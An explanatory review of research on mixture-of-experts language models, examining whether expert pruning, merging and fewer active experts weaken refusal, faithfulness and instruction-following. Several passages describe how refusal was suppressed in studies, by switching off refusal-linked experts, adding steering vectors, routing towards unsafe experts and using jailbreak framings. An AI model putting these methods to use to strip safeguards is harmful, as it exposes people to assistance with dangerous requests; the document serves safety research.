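# How expert pruning, expert merging and safety fine-tuning affect refusal, honesty and instruction-following in mixture-of-experts language models

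## Experts, routers and what counts as losing a behaviour

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a language model in which some layers contain many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and each token (a word or part of a word) passes through only a few of them. In each of these layers, a small network called the router scores the experts for every token and selects the highest-scoring ones. This design lets developers add parameters, the numerical weights a model learns in training, without a proportional increase in computation per token. Most recent open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, use this design, as Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues note in *SafeStart* (2026), a study of refusal in models that run fewer experts than usual.

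The saving does not extend to memory, because different tokens need different experts and the whole set has to stay loaded. Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token. The router selects 16 of 896 experts for each token, and 2 more always run. At four bits per weight, the model takes up roughly 1.4 terabytes, several times what a single graphics processor holds. The larger version of DeepSeek V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters and activates 49 billion per token, according to its model card (DeepSeek, 2026).

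Engineers therefore look for experts they can do without. Expert pruning deletes whole experts, and expert merging replaces several experts with one that combines their weights. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) deleted half the experts of two large models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2, and performance on code generation fell by at most 2%. A related technique, active-expert reduction, speeds up the model by running fewer experts per token, but keeps them all in memory.

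Engineers who delete, merge or skip experts mostly test the resulting model on knowledge, mathematics and coding. Those tests don't measure whether the model still refuses to help with a poisoning, avoids repeating a popular falsehood, or answers in three bullet points when asked to. The first question is therefore whether these changes damage refusal, honesty or instruction-following more than they damage general ability. The second is whether safety training produces refusal by changing which experts harmful requests reach or by changing the experts themselves. If it works mainly through routing, a later shift in routing could undo it.

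### The layer, step by step

Most language models alternate attention layers, which carry information between tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. An MoE layer takes the place of a feed-forward layer. For a token whose internal representation is the vector $x$, the router computes one score $p_i$ per expert, usually with the softmax function, which makes the scores positive and makes them sum to one over all the experts. It keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores, a set written $S$. Each selected expert computes its own output $f_i(x)$, and the layer multiplies that output by a gate weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

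$$y = \sum_{i \in S} w_i\,f_i(x) \;+\; c\,h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the output of a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of routing. Its multiplier $c$ is 1 in some models and a learned gate in others, and the term is absent in models without shared experts. Every MoE layer has its own router and experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model that appears throughout this literature, has 48 such layers with 128 experts each, for a total of 6,144 experts.

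Some models use the scores directly as gate weights, $w_i = p_i$. Others renormalize, dividing each selected score by the sum of the selected scores so that the gate mass, which is the sum of the gate weights, is always the same, normally one. The nine models that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested include both kinds.

| Model | Developer | Experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts | Renormalizes |
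|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Alibaba | 60 | 4 | 1 | no |
| Qwen2-57B-A14B | Alibaba | 64 | 8 | 1 | no |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | DeepSeek | 64 | 6 | 2 | no |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | DeepSeek | 64 | 6 | 2 | no |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Allen Institute for AI | 64 | 8 | 0 | no |
| Moonlight-16B | Moonshot AI | 64 | 6 | 2 | yes |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | Ant Group | 64 | 6 | 2 | yes |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Alibaba | 128 | 8 | 0 | yes |
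| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI | 32 | 4 | 0 | yes |

The difference matters once somebody removes an expert. If a layer selects four experts for a token, with scores 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and does not renormalize them, the gate mass is their sum, 0.50. The other half of the probability belongs to experts that the router did not select. Lowering $k$ from four to three drops the last expert and leaves the other three weights unchanged, so the gate mass falls to 0.45. The routed experts together then carry 10% less weight than in training, while the shared expert and the signal from earlier layers stay as strong as before. In three of the models that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues examined, that loss of weight alone, with no expert removed, raised harmful compliance.

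With renormalization, the same four experts start with weights of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. After the cut, the three remaining weights rise to about 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22, and the sum is still one. Kim, Soro and Hwang show in *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) that the output nevertheless changes size. If the experts' outputs are of similar length and point in largely unrelated directions, the squared length of their weighted sum is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. In the example, that sum rises from 0.30 to about 0.36, so the output grows roughly 9% longer, because three unrelated vectors cancel one another less than four do.

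Kim, Soro and Hwang found that using fewer experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B increased the variance of layer 24's output, from 0.0022 with the usual eight experts to 0.0042 with four and 0.0083 with two. The enlarged output feeds into the next layers, whose routers begin to pick different experts. With four experts, the model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, dropped from 68.2% to 38.0%. Rescaling each layer's output to its usual mean and spread brought the score back to 64.6% without restoring any experts. Most of the drop therefore came from the change in scale rather than from missing expertise. Experiments that find less refusal after removing experts need to account for the same possibility.

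Unlike lowering $k$, permanently deleting an expert still leaves each token with $k$ experts. If the router would have sent a token to the deleted expert, it uses the next expert in its ranking instead, one that the original model would not have used for that token.

### How a model comes to refuse

A pretrained model continues text. Instruction tuning trains it on requests paired with good answers, and safety training adds requests that it should decline. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) name the three usual methods. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a written refusal, token by token. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that people prefer. Direct preference optimization adjusts the model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward step.

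Unless the developer freezes some weights, these methods update the attention layers, the router and the experts together, and more than one of these parts can learn a new behaviour. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, trained three MoE models on mathematics and on classifying users' intentions, updating only selected parts each time. The average score was 68.6% when only the experts were updated and 61.7% when only attention was.

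Fine-tuning can also change routing. In *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026), ordinary supervised fine-tuning shifted the routing distributions significantly, while the paper's proposed method left routing almost unchanged and changed the experts' outputs more. *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) similarly suggests that when attention and expert weights can change, training can reduce error by changing what experts compute instead of which experts the router selects.

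These three studies dealt with ordinary skills. On refusal, Liang and colleagues argue that training can succeed simply by routing harmful requests to experts that already behave safely, without correcting the rest. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) suppressed refusal in three MoE models by adding a vector to their hidden states. They concluded that refusal is spread unevenly across the architecture and has no single mechanism. The signals they found also differed from those in the choice of experts, which is a reason not to infer refusal from routing statistics alone.

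### Two meanings of "safety-critical"

Researchers use the phrase "safety-critical expert" for two nearly opposite things. One is the refusal-linked expert, whose removal makes the model refuse harmful requests less often. The other is the jailbreak-activated expert, which the model uses more when a disguised harmful request succeeds than when it refuses the plain version. (A jailbreak is a rewording or framing that gets a model to answer what it would otherwise decline.)

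*SAFEx* (2025) uses the phrase in the refusal-linked sense. The researchers collect plain harmful requests and jailbroken versions of them, draw repeated samples from each group, and keep the experts that rank among the most active in every sample. Experts that rank high for both groups count as detectors of harmful content. Experts that rank high only for the plain requests, which the model tends to refuse, count as controllers of the response. The researchers test the controllers by switching them off and checking whether the refusal rate drops. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) use the phrase the same way in *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*.

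Liang and colleagues start from similar pairs and subtract the other way round. They keep only pairs in which the model refuses the plain request and answers the disguised one, and compute for each expert

$$\Delta = P(\text{active} \mid \text{jailbreak}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{plain request}).$$

Liang and colleagues call experts whose $\Delta$ exceeds a threshold "Safety-Critical Experts". A *SAFEx* controller is more active on plain requests than on jailbreaks, so its $\Delta$ will usually be negative and it won't qualify. Someone compressing a model would want to keep the refusal-linked experts, whereas Liang and colleagues retrain the jailbreak-activated ones so that they refuse. A claim that pruning "removes safety-critical experts" could therefore imply less refusal or, just possibly, more, depending on which kind of expert is meant.

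In either case, an expert's activity is weaker evidence than the effect of removing it. Jailbreak prompts tend to be longer and stranger than plain ones, and one that Liang and colleagues used, FlipAttack, scrambles the order of the text. An expert may activate in response to the odd spelling and have nothing to do with the harm. Only intervening on the expert can distinguish a response to the spelling from a response to the harm.

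### Measuring refusal and its neighbours

The harmful compliance rate, also called the attack success rate or the harmfulness score, is the share of harmful requests that a model answers. Because a study can involve tens of thousands of responses, another model usually labels them. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier, with a second classifier as a check, and had two people label 587 responses without knowing which version of the model had written them. The two people agreed on 97.3% of the responses. Llama Guard 3 was strict about partial answers, marking as harmful 89 to 97% of those that appeared when the model ran fewer experts.

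Rates from different papers are not directly comparable. Kim, Song and colleagues used a later version of Llama Guard and a different set of requests, while Liang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model. The framing of the request affects the rates even more. In Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues' data, the unmodified Qwen1.5-MoE answered 7.6% of harmful requests put plainly, 46.6% when the prompt forbade apologies and disclaimers, and 79.9% when the prompt dictated the opening words of the answer. Rerunning the same unmodified models with the prompts in a different order shifted the rate by up to 2.75 percentage points, so a two-point change in a single run means little.

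A model that refuses every request has a harmful compliance rate of zero, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model turns down. The usual test, XSTest, consists of safe questions with alarming wording, such as how to kill a process on a computer. A model too damaged to write sentences also gets a good score on harmful compliance. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues left two heavy settings of one expert-skipping method out of their safety results on DeepSeek-V2-Lite because the output had become unreliable.

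Researchers commonly test honesty with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. They commonly test instruction-following with IFEval, which uses instructions such as a word limit or a required format so that a program can check whether the model followed them, without a human or model judge.

### Selective degradation

A compressed model that refuses less may just be worse overall. It is therefore worth testing whether the degradation is selective, meaning that one behaviour declines more than general ability does, or more than it would if random experts were deleted. These two criteria require separate comparisons.

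Comparing refusal with general ability helps show whether the damage is selective. If harmful compliance rises by 15 points while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, fall by one, then refusal has suffered disproportionately. If MMLU falls by 20 points as well, refusal has probably declined along with everything else. But measured general ability depends heavily on the test. Halving the active experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered its MATH score by 30 points but its MMLU score by only 7. Lasby and colleagues point out that software usually scores multiple-choice tests from the probabilities of the listed answers, without the model writing any text. Because a refusal is written text, comparing it with MMLU alone will tend to make the damage look more selective than it is. A fair comparison includes a task with written answers, such as the school mathematics problems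 of GSM8K.

A one-point change in harmful compliance is also not equivalent to a one-point change in accuracy. When a jailbreak already succeeds half the time, many requests are near the threshold between refusal and compliance, where any small disturbance, even one harmless in itself, can turn a refusal into an answer. Experimenters can test for this by deleting the same number of random experts from the same layers, and repeating the draw several times, to see how refusal responds to an untargeted disturbance of similar size. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, used a similar control. The researchers boosted the router's scores for experts tied to a subject area, then gave an identical boost to the same number of random experts in each layer, to rule out the possibility that any change to the routing would have helped.

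Random deletion is a weak baseline, though, because the router seldom selects many of the experts, and deleting those changes little. Matching the random experts to the targeted ones by how often the router uses them makes the test stricter. The two comparisons can also lead to different conclusions. A pruning method might damage refusal far more than GSM8K performance, but damage refusal no more than random deletion does. Refusal would then be fragile under any sort of pruning, and a better way of choosing which experts to delete might not preserve it.

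## Whether refusal depends on a few experts

A compression method that keeps the experts most useful for general tasks ignores their role in refusal. If refusal depends on a dozen experts out of thousands, the damage depends on whether the method happens to delete those experts. If refusal depends slightly on many experts, it should weaken gradually as experts are removed, much as arithmetic would. Researchers have found evidence for both possibilities, sometimes in the same model.

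### Evidence for concentration

The best-known evidence comes from *SAFEx*, which separates experts that detect harmful content from experts that control the response. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the control group contains 12 of the model's 6,144 experts, or about 0.2%. Switching off those 12 reduced the model's refusal rate on plain harmful requests from 93.6% to 71.6%. The abstract describes this as a reduction "by 22%", meaning 22 percentage points; the relative reduction is 23.5%. Refusal rates fell by about as much in three other models, including Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x7B, which has only eight experts per layer and selects two for each token.

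| Model | Experts switched off | Routed experts in total | Refusal before | Refusal after | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% | 22.0 | 23.5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 | 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% | 22.4 | 25.6% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 | 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% | 20.8 | 24.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 | 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% | 19.6 | 27.7% |

These are large effects for only 12 experts, but the model still refused most of the requests without them. Jailbreak versions of the same requests reduced refusals more, lowering Qwen3-30B-A3B's refusal rate to 45.2% with every expert in place.

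The preprint of *SAFEx* doesn't test how switching off 12 random experts affects the refusal rate, which would be a useful comparison. It uses random experts only as a baseline for the detection group. A simple classifier distinguishes harmful from harmless requests better when it reads a detection expert's output than when it reads a random neighbour's. The detection experts' outputs therefore contain this information, but it may not affect whether the model refuses. For the control group, the closest baseline is a set of 15 experts from a less careful version of the selection. Switching those off lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's refusal rate by only 7.0 points, so losing a dozen or so experts doesn't automatically lower it by 22.

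*Frequency Is Not Sensitivity Identifying Safety-Sensitive Experts in Sparse MoE LLM* (2026) compares the effects of suppressing three groups of experts: those with the most influence on refusal by its measure, those the router used most, and random ones, averaged over ten draws. The groups were matched by how much of the routing they received. When each group accounted for about 5% of the routing in a DeepSeek model, refusals fell by 28.05% for the influential experts, 9.76% for the most used and 5.61% for the random ones. These are relative figures, consistent with a baseline of 82 refusals, of which 23, 8 and on average 4.6 disappeared. Suppressing the influential experts reduced refusals more than the random average in all 25 such comparisons. In OLMoE, suppressing random or heavily used experts made the model refuse more often.

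The same experiments give less support to the idea that a dozen experts are enough. In the Qwen3 model, suppressing ten influential experts reduced refusals by 1.06%, which looks like one refusal out of 94. It took 57 experts to reach 21.28%, roughly the reduction *SAFEx* reported for 12. The two studies chose experts differently, and probably used different requests and judges, so it's hard to say which number is closer to the truth. It seems well supported that refusal depends much more on some experts than on others, but the number of such experts is far less certain. Their role is also unclear. *RASET* (2026) warns that an expert whose removal disrupts refusal may only have helped produce stock refusal phrases, or fluent text in general.

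Changing which experts a model uses affects its faithfulness to a source text as well as refusal. A faithful model answers from the document it has been given and not from memory. In *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) shifted models towards experts associated with document-based answers and measured the percentage of faithful responses before and after.

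| Test | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-120B | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents that contradict one another | 28 → 45 | 74 → 88 | 40 → 45 |
| Document without the answer | 47 → 59 | 37 → 43 | 26 → 38 |
| Passage altered to contain false facts | 52 → 57 | 35 → 42 | 68 → 70 |
| Trivia passage with altered facts | 81 → 85 | 52 → 64 | 82 → 82 |
| One false sentence, then a question | 81 → 97 | 83 → 97 | 97 → 94 |
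| Ordinary reading comprehension (control) | 95 → 95 | 95 → 98 | 84 → 83 |

Ordinary reading comprehension hardly changed, so the effect was fairly specific to faithfulness. The gains don't show that the model became more honest, because it scores higher on three of the tests by repeating a falsehood in the document. In one of the paper's examples, the document attributes the iPod to Google, and Qwen3-30B-A3B answered "Apple" before the change and "Google" after it. These experts seem to affect which source the model relies on, and whether that makes its answers truer depends on the source.

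The full effect required suppressing hundreds of these experts. On the test with one false sentence, suppressing 100 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B raised faithfulness from 81% to 86%, and suppressing 200 raised it to 93%. The gain levelled off at 97% with 500 experts, about 8% of the model's total. The choice of experts clearly mattered, since a different ranking of them never raised faithfulness above 84% and lowered it to 78% with 1,000 suppressed.

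Fayyaz and colleagues could also raise the share of safe responses by up to 20 percentage points or lower it by up to 41, with little change in fluency. They concluded that safety training leaves some combinations of experts unsafe, even in models that normally refuse.

### Evidence for spread

The refusal-steering experiments by Marbut and colleagues suggest the opposite. They found a vector that suppresses refusal when applied to a whole layer's output, then measured how much of its effect they could reproduce with a vector derived from one expert. When they could choose an expert from anywhere in the model, its vector reproduced 78% of the effect on average. When they were restricted to the location where the whole-layer vector worked best, one expert reproduced 54%, and all the selected experts there together reproduced 61%. The rest of the signal must come from outside the experts, either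 from attention or from what earlier layers added to the representation.

These percentages somewhat overstate the single expert's effect because they are ratios of harmful compliance rates, and the unmodified models already answered some harmful requests. OLMoE answered 64% of harmful requests with no intervention and 90% with the whole-layer vector, so doing nothing would count as recovering 71%. Subtracting the unmodified models' compliance first lowers the two single-expert averages to about 73% and 45%.

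The averages also hide large differences between models. At the fixed location, one expert recovered 95 to 100% of the effect in OLMoE, 16 to 69% in GPT-OSS-20B and 1 to 49% in Mixtral. Mixtral's compliance was no higher than the unmodified model's, so the single expert contributed nothing at that location.

Part of the variation came from the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the user's message. In GPT-OSS-20B, the fixed single expert recovered 69% of the effect with no system prompt, 53% with a brief instruction to refuse, and 16% with fuller safety guidance. Marbut and colleagues suggest that refusals prompted by instructions depend on attention, while refusals learned in training depend on the feed-forward experts. This remains a hypothesis because they did not isolate attention's contribution. If it is right, deleting experts would leave part of the refusal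 mechanism intact, and a good system prompt might protect a compressed model more than it protects the original.

Marbut and colleagues also checked whether the experts that the router favours on harmful requests are the ones that carry the refusal signal. They found some connection in GPT-OSS-20B, where vectors from the favoured experts produced 32% compliance on average with no system prompt, against 12% for random experts. In OLMoE the averages were 27% and 28%. In Mixtral with the brief safety instruction, vectors from the random experts produced more compliance, 21% against 4%. This fits the finding in *RASET* that routing in safety-trained models mostly follows topic. The router's preferences can also be weak. In GPT-OSS-20B, the four selected experts, out of 32, together hold about 15% of the routing probability, compared with 12.5% if the router had no preference.

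Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, reached a similar view of Mixtral. The 174 most-used of its 256 experts accounted for 80% of routing on harmful prompts, compared with 176 on harmless ones, and most experts served both. The analysis covered only ten prompts of each kind, too few to rule out smaller differences.

Siddiky then suppressed five experts in Mixtral and counted refusals on 100 harmful requests. Refusals fell from 24 to 14 (42%) with one choice of experts and from 34 to 22 (35%) with another. Siddiky concludes that safety-relevant routing is distributed, but *SAFEx* took a smaller relative loss in the same model, 28%, as evidence that it is concentrated. On Mixtral, the two studies therefore differ more in their interpretations than in their results. The counts are also noisy, since the unmodified model refused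 24 requests in one of Siddiky's experiments and 34 in the other, a gap as large as the first effect. In *SAFEx*, it refused 70.8% of a different set of requests.

Social bias is a clearer example of a behavior spread across many experts. Lee and Choi (2026), in *Routing Sensitivity Without Controllability*, found that mentioning a person's gender, race or other social group changed the routing in all five models they examined. They then tried to reduce stereotyping by changing the routing, and measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in a pair. Nothing they tried had a significant effect in Mixtral, Qwen1.5-MoE or Qwen3-30B-A3B. DeepSeek-MoE-16B improved slightly, but the change was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Only OLMoE changed reliably. It favored the stereotyped sentence in 63.5% of pairs, down from 67.9%, but its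 score on TruthfulQA also fell, from 25.0% to 18.7%.

To find out why, Lee and Choi switched off groups of ten experts in OLMoE:

| Ten experts switched off | Change in TruthfulQA | Change in stereotype preference |
|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive to demographic wording | −6.3 points | −8.6 points |
| Random (average) | −2.7 points | −3.6 points |
| Least sensitive | −0.3 points | −1.6 points |

Lee and Choi interpret this as entanglement, meaning that the experts involved in stereotyping also hold knowledge the model needs. The ten sensitive experts had 2.3 to 2.4 times the effect of random experts on both measures, so they may simply matter more for everything. With 300 questions, the TruthfulQA losses amount to about 19, 8 and 1 answers. Stereotype preference is measured by comparing probabilities, and the shifts in it did not carry over to generated text. Across roughly 10,000 passages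 per model, Lee and Choi found no significant change in toxicity for OLMoE or DeepSeek-MoE-16B.

The most direct test of a single expert concerns ordinary concepts. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) used fill-in-the-blank prompts about religion and clock times, and removed one expert in one layer that Qwen3-30B-A3B had itself selected. As a control, they removed a matched expert with no link to the concept. For religion, removing the linked expert lowered the probability of religious words by 0.26 percentage points more than removing the control expert did, with a confidence interval from a 0.62-point loss to a 0.04-point gain. With a control expert that produced outputs of similar size, the difference was 0.09 points. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. The clock-time test could hardly have detected a loss of probability, because the probability was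 already 99.98% before the expert was removed. Athmaram and colleagues call the test inconclusive and suggest that the model may compensate for one missing expert.

### How both can hold

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different interventions. Amplifying one expert's signal can show that its output is sufficient to change behaviour, whereas removing the expert tests whether it is necessary. Athmaram and colleagues tried both in the same model. When they promoted the religion-linked expert in each middle layer, at about the weight a top-ranked expert normally gets, religious words became 3.45 times as probable. Random experts given the same weight had no such effect. But removing one linked expert from one layer made no measurable difference. The 78% figure from Marbut and colleagues is likewise evidence of what one expert's output contains. Several experts' outputs could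 each contain most of the same signal, in which case no single expert would be necessary.

Compensation by the rest of the model would explain why. The router's next choice replaces a missing expert, the other selected experts still contribute, and later layers can correct earlier errors. This compensation can hide damage until something else also goes wrong. Fayyaz and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B on 50 harmful requests. Its answers were 90% safe when they shifted it towards unsafe experts, 100% safe when they used a known jailbreak prompt, and 0% safe when they did both. Overlapping safeguards would produce this result, but so would a single safeguard that neither method was strong enough to overcome alone.

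Refusal may also be easier to change than other behaviours because the first few words of a reply strongly influence the rest. Athmaram and colleagues found a similar effect with formats. Pushing Qwen3-30B-A3B towards experts used for clock times raised the share of digits in its output from 9% to 79%. Pushing only during the first four tokens raised it to 60%, since digits already written make further digits likely. A push towards the experts for money made words about money more probable but left the text almost unchanged. A reply that starts with an apology tends to continue as a refusal, so refusal plausibly behaves more like a format than a topic. If so, a small change in a few experts could switch a whole reply between refusing and complying, even though the knowledge behind the decision is widely spread. None of these studies tested this explanation for refusal.

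The effect of a push also varies by model. The same kind of push towards religion made religious words 7.1 times as probable as a random push did in Qwen3-30B-A3B, 3.2 times in Qwen1.5-MoE, 1.3 times in OLMoE and 0.2 times in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Some of that variation comes from how each model weights its experts. OLMoE doesn't renormalize its expert weights, so promoting an expert raised its gate mass from about 0.4 to 0.98. With gate mass that high, the push towards clock times had no effect on the share of digits in the text. When Athmaram and colleagues held gate mass at its usual level, the share rose from 4% to 28%. If a comparison between models ignores gate mass, a difference in weighting can therefore look like a difference in how behaviour is organized.

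Refusal may not depend on experts in the same way that bias does. When Lee and Choi applied the *SAFEx* selection method to stereotyping in OLMoE, the model's preference moved only from 67.9% to 67.7%. They accept that refusal may depend on a small set of experts but argue that stereotyping doesn't. Their OLMoE results support the claim about stereotyping, since targeting five experts changed the preference by 0.3 points and targeting 50 changed it by 4.7.

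### What this implies for compression

If refusal in Qwen3-30B-A3B depended on 12 experts, deleting half of all experts at random would remove six of the 12 on average, and the chance of keeping all 12 would be about 1 in 4,000. Deleting a quarter would remove three on average and keep all 12 about 3% of the time. Actual pruning methods score each expert on a small sample of text, called calibration data, and use the scores to choose which experts to delete. The *SAFEx* control experts are among the most active on plain harmful requests, so a method that favours active experts would probably keep them if the sample contained such requests. It might delete them if the sample were entirely code. Two compressed models could then have the same coding scores and very different refusal rates.

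If refusal depends on a few experts, the problem would at least be easy to fix. An engineer could exempt the refusal-linked experts from deletion, which would mean protecting only 0.2% of the model's experts if 12 were enough, or retrain the jailbreak-activated ones, as Liang and colleagues propose. The experiments that needed 57 experts for refusal, or 500 for faithfulness, suggest that more would need protection. Even 500 would fit easily in a model that keeps half of its 6,144 experts, though every protected expert takes the place of one that the pruning method ranked as more useful.

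If refusal is spread across many experts, exempting a list of them from pruning won't preserve it. Refusal should decline along with the model's other abilities, and deleting random experts should harm it about as much as deleting chosen ones. The remedies would be to delete fewer experts or to train the model again afterwards. The OLMoE results suggest that removing the experts behind stereotyping also lowers the TruthfulQA score. A pruning method that removed those experts by accident would lower the score more than random deletion would.

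When one expert is removed from a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the 127 others in that layer can compensate. Deleting half the experts also removes many of those substitutes, so a model that still refuses after any single removal could abruptly stop refusing at some level of pruning.

On balance, the evidence suggests that refusal depends on some experts more than others, probably on dozens or more in the larger models, and partly on attention. Researchers could measure how uneven this dependence is by pruning many copies of the same model, each time deleting the same number of randomly chosen experts in each layer. If refusal rates varied widely between copies while general ability stayed about the same, that would point to a small set of critical experts.

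## How experts are deleted or merged

Whether a refusal-linked expert survives pruning depends on the scoring formula and on what the calibration data contain.

### One-shot pruning

One-shot pruning selects the experts to delete after a single pass over the calibration data and involves no further training. It has four steps.

1. Run the calibration data through the unmodified model. For every token, record which experts the router selects, their gate weights and the size of their outputs.
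2. Combine these records into one score per expert.
3. In each layer, delete the lowest-scoring experts, usually a quarter or a half of them. Shared experts stay.
4. Delete the matching rows of the router, which holds one row of weights per expert, so that it ranks only the experts that remain.

Engineers rely on scores because they can't test every combination of experts. There are more than $10^{17}$ ways to choose which 30 of 60 experts to keep in a single layer.

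The calibration samples are small. *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used about half a million tokens. Lasby and colleagues used about two million for models of up to 110 billion parameters. *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used 25 questions per subject, along with the model's own answers. Pruning reduces memory roughly in proportion to the share of experts deleted. In Liu and colleagues' tests, deleting half the experts reduced the memory needed to load Qwen3-30B-A3B from 56.9 to 29.9 gigabytes.

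### Scoring the experts

Let $X_j$ be the set of calibration tokens that the router sends to expert $j$, and let $N_j$ be the number of tokens in it. For a token $x$, let $w_j(x)$ be the expert's gate weight and $\lVert f_j(x)\rVert$ the length of the expert's output vector $f_j(x)$. The common scores combine these quantities in different ways.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Frequency | $N_j$ |
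| Summed gate weight | $\sum_{x\in X_j} w_j(x)$ |
| Activation norm | $\sum_{x\in X_j} \lVert f_j(x)\rVert$ |
| EASY-EP | $\sum_{x\in X_j} w_j(x)\,\lVert f_j(x)\rVert\,t(x)$ |
| REAP | $\frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{x\in X_j} w_j(x)\,\lVert f_j(x)\rVert$ |
| Mean activation norm | $\frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{x\in X_j} \lVert f_j(x)\rVert$ |

Frequency counts every selection equally, even if the expert's gate weight was tiny. Summed gate weight corrects for that but ignores the output, and an expert with a large gate weight can still produce a short vector that hardly changes anything. Activation norm measures the output's length but ignores the gate weight. EASY-EP, from Dong and colleagues, multiplies gate weight by output length and by a token factor $t(x)$, which is one minus the cosine similarity between the token's representation before and after the routed experts' output is added. Tokens that the experts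 change a lot therefore count for more.

REAP, the method of Lasby and colleagues, uses the same product of weight and length but averages it over the tokens that reach the expert. The first four scores are sums, so they grow with every additional token. REAP's average can be high for an expert that the router seldom selects, if that expert contributes strongly when selected. Lasby and colleagues chose the average to avoid deleting rarely used specialists.

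The choice of score makes a large difference when a model loses many experts. Dong and colleagues pruned DeepSeek-R1, which has 256 experts per layer, separately for each subject they tested. The full model averaged 67.2% over eight tests. With half the experts deleted, it averaged 66.6% under EASY-EP, 56.5% under summed gate weight, 31.6% under frequency and 17.4% when experts were deleted at random. With three quarters deleted, it averaged 45.2% under EASY-EP but 2.6% under frequency, which was no better than the 3.3% under random deletion.

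Liu and colleagues found that the best score for choosing which experts to delete varied with the model, the test and the calibration data. They traced much of this variation to whether a score was a sum or an average. When they scored the same model on web text, code and mathematics, averaging gave much the same experts to delete each time, while summing gave more varied ones. Leaving out the gate weight made the choices even more consistent. They recommend mean activation norm for a model that must stay good at a wide range of tasks, and scores that include frequency and gate weight for a model with one known task.

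### An example with four experts

In a hypothetical layer with four experts, the router selects one expert for each of 1,000 calibration tokens. Expert D is linked to refusal, and the sample includes a few harmful requests.

| Expert | Tokens received | Mean weighted output (REAP) | Sum of weighted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0.6 | 300 |
| B | 300 | 0.5 | 150 |
| C | 195 | 0.3 | 58.5 |
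| D | 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |

If one expert must be deleted, ranking by frequency removes D, which received only five tokens. REAP removes C, which has the lowest mean, and keeps D, which has the highest. The last column gives the sum, which is EASY-EP without its token factor, and D ranks lowest there too. EASY-EP would keep D only if its tokens were weighted, on average, more than 13 times as heavily as C's.

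Suppose the harmful requests are now removed from the sample, and five tokens of ordinary text still reach D, with a mean weighted output of 0.1. REAP then deletes D too. D itself has not changed, but the sample no longer contains the text on which it matters. If no token reached D, its REAP score would be zero divided by zero, and software that records this as zero would also delete it.

Adding two harmful tokens on which D's weighted output is 0.9 is enough to reverse the result under REAP, because it raises D's mean to 0.33, just above C's 0.3. D would need 65 such tokens to pass C on the summed score and 191 to pass it on frequency. REAP's advantage shrinks if D also processes many ordinary tokens, because they pull its mean down. With 100 ordinary tokens at 0.1, D would need 34 harmful ones to escape deletion.

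### What the calibration sample leaves out

A model can lose most or all of an ability, such as coding, that the sample doesn't cover. Liu and colleagues deleted a quarter of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, once using scores from C4, a collection of web pages, and once using scores from programming exercises.

| Score used | Coding, web-text sample | School mathematics, web-text sample | Coding, programming sample |
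|---|---|---|---|
| No experts deleted | 87.1% | 92.3% | 87.1% |
| Frequency | 0.0% | 90.4% | 86.2% |
| Summed gate weight | 0.3% | 91.3% | 85.1% |
| Activation norm | 0.1% | 91.0% | 86.4% |
| REAP | 59.9% | 87.9% | 85.2% |
| Mean activation norm | 86.8% | 93.7% | 87.1% |

With the web-text sample, three of the scores produced models that could hardly write a working program but solved school mathematics problems almost as well as before. Testing only mathematics would have missed the damage. Refusal could disappear in the same way, because web text, programming exercises and mathematics problems contain few harmful requests followed by refusals.

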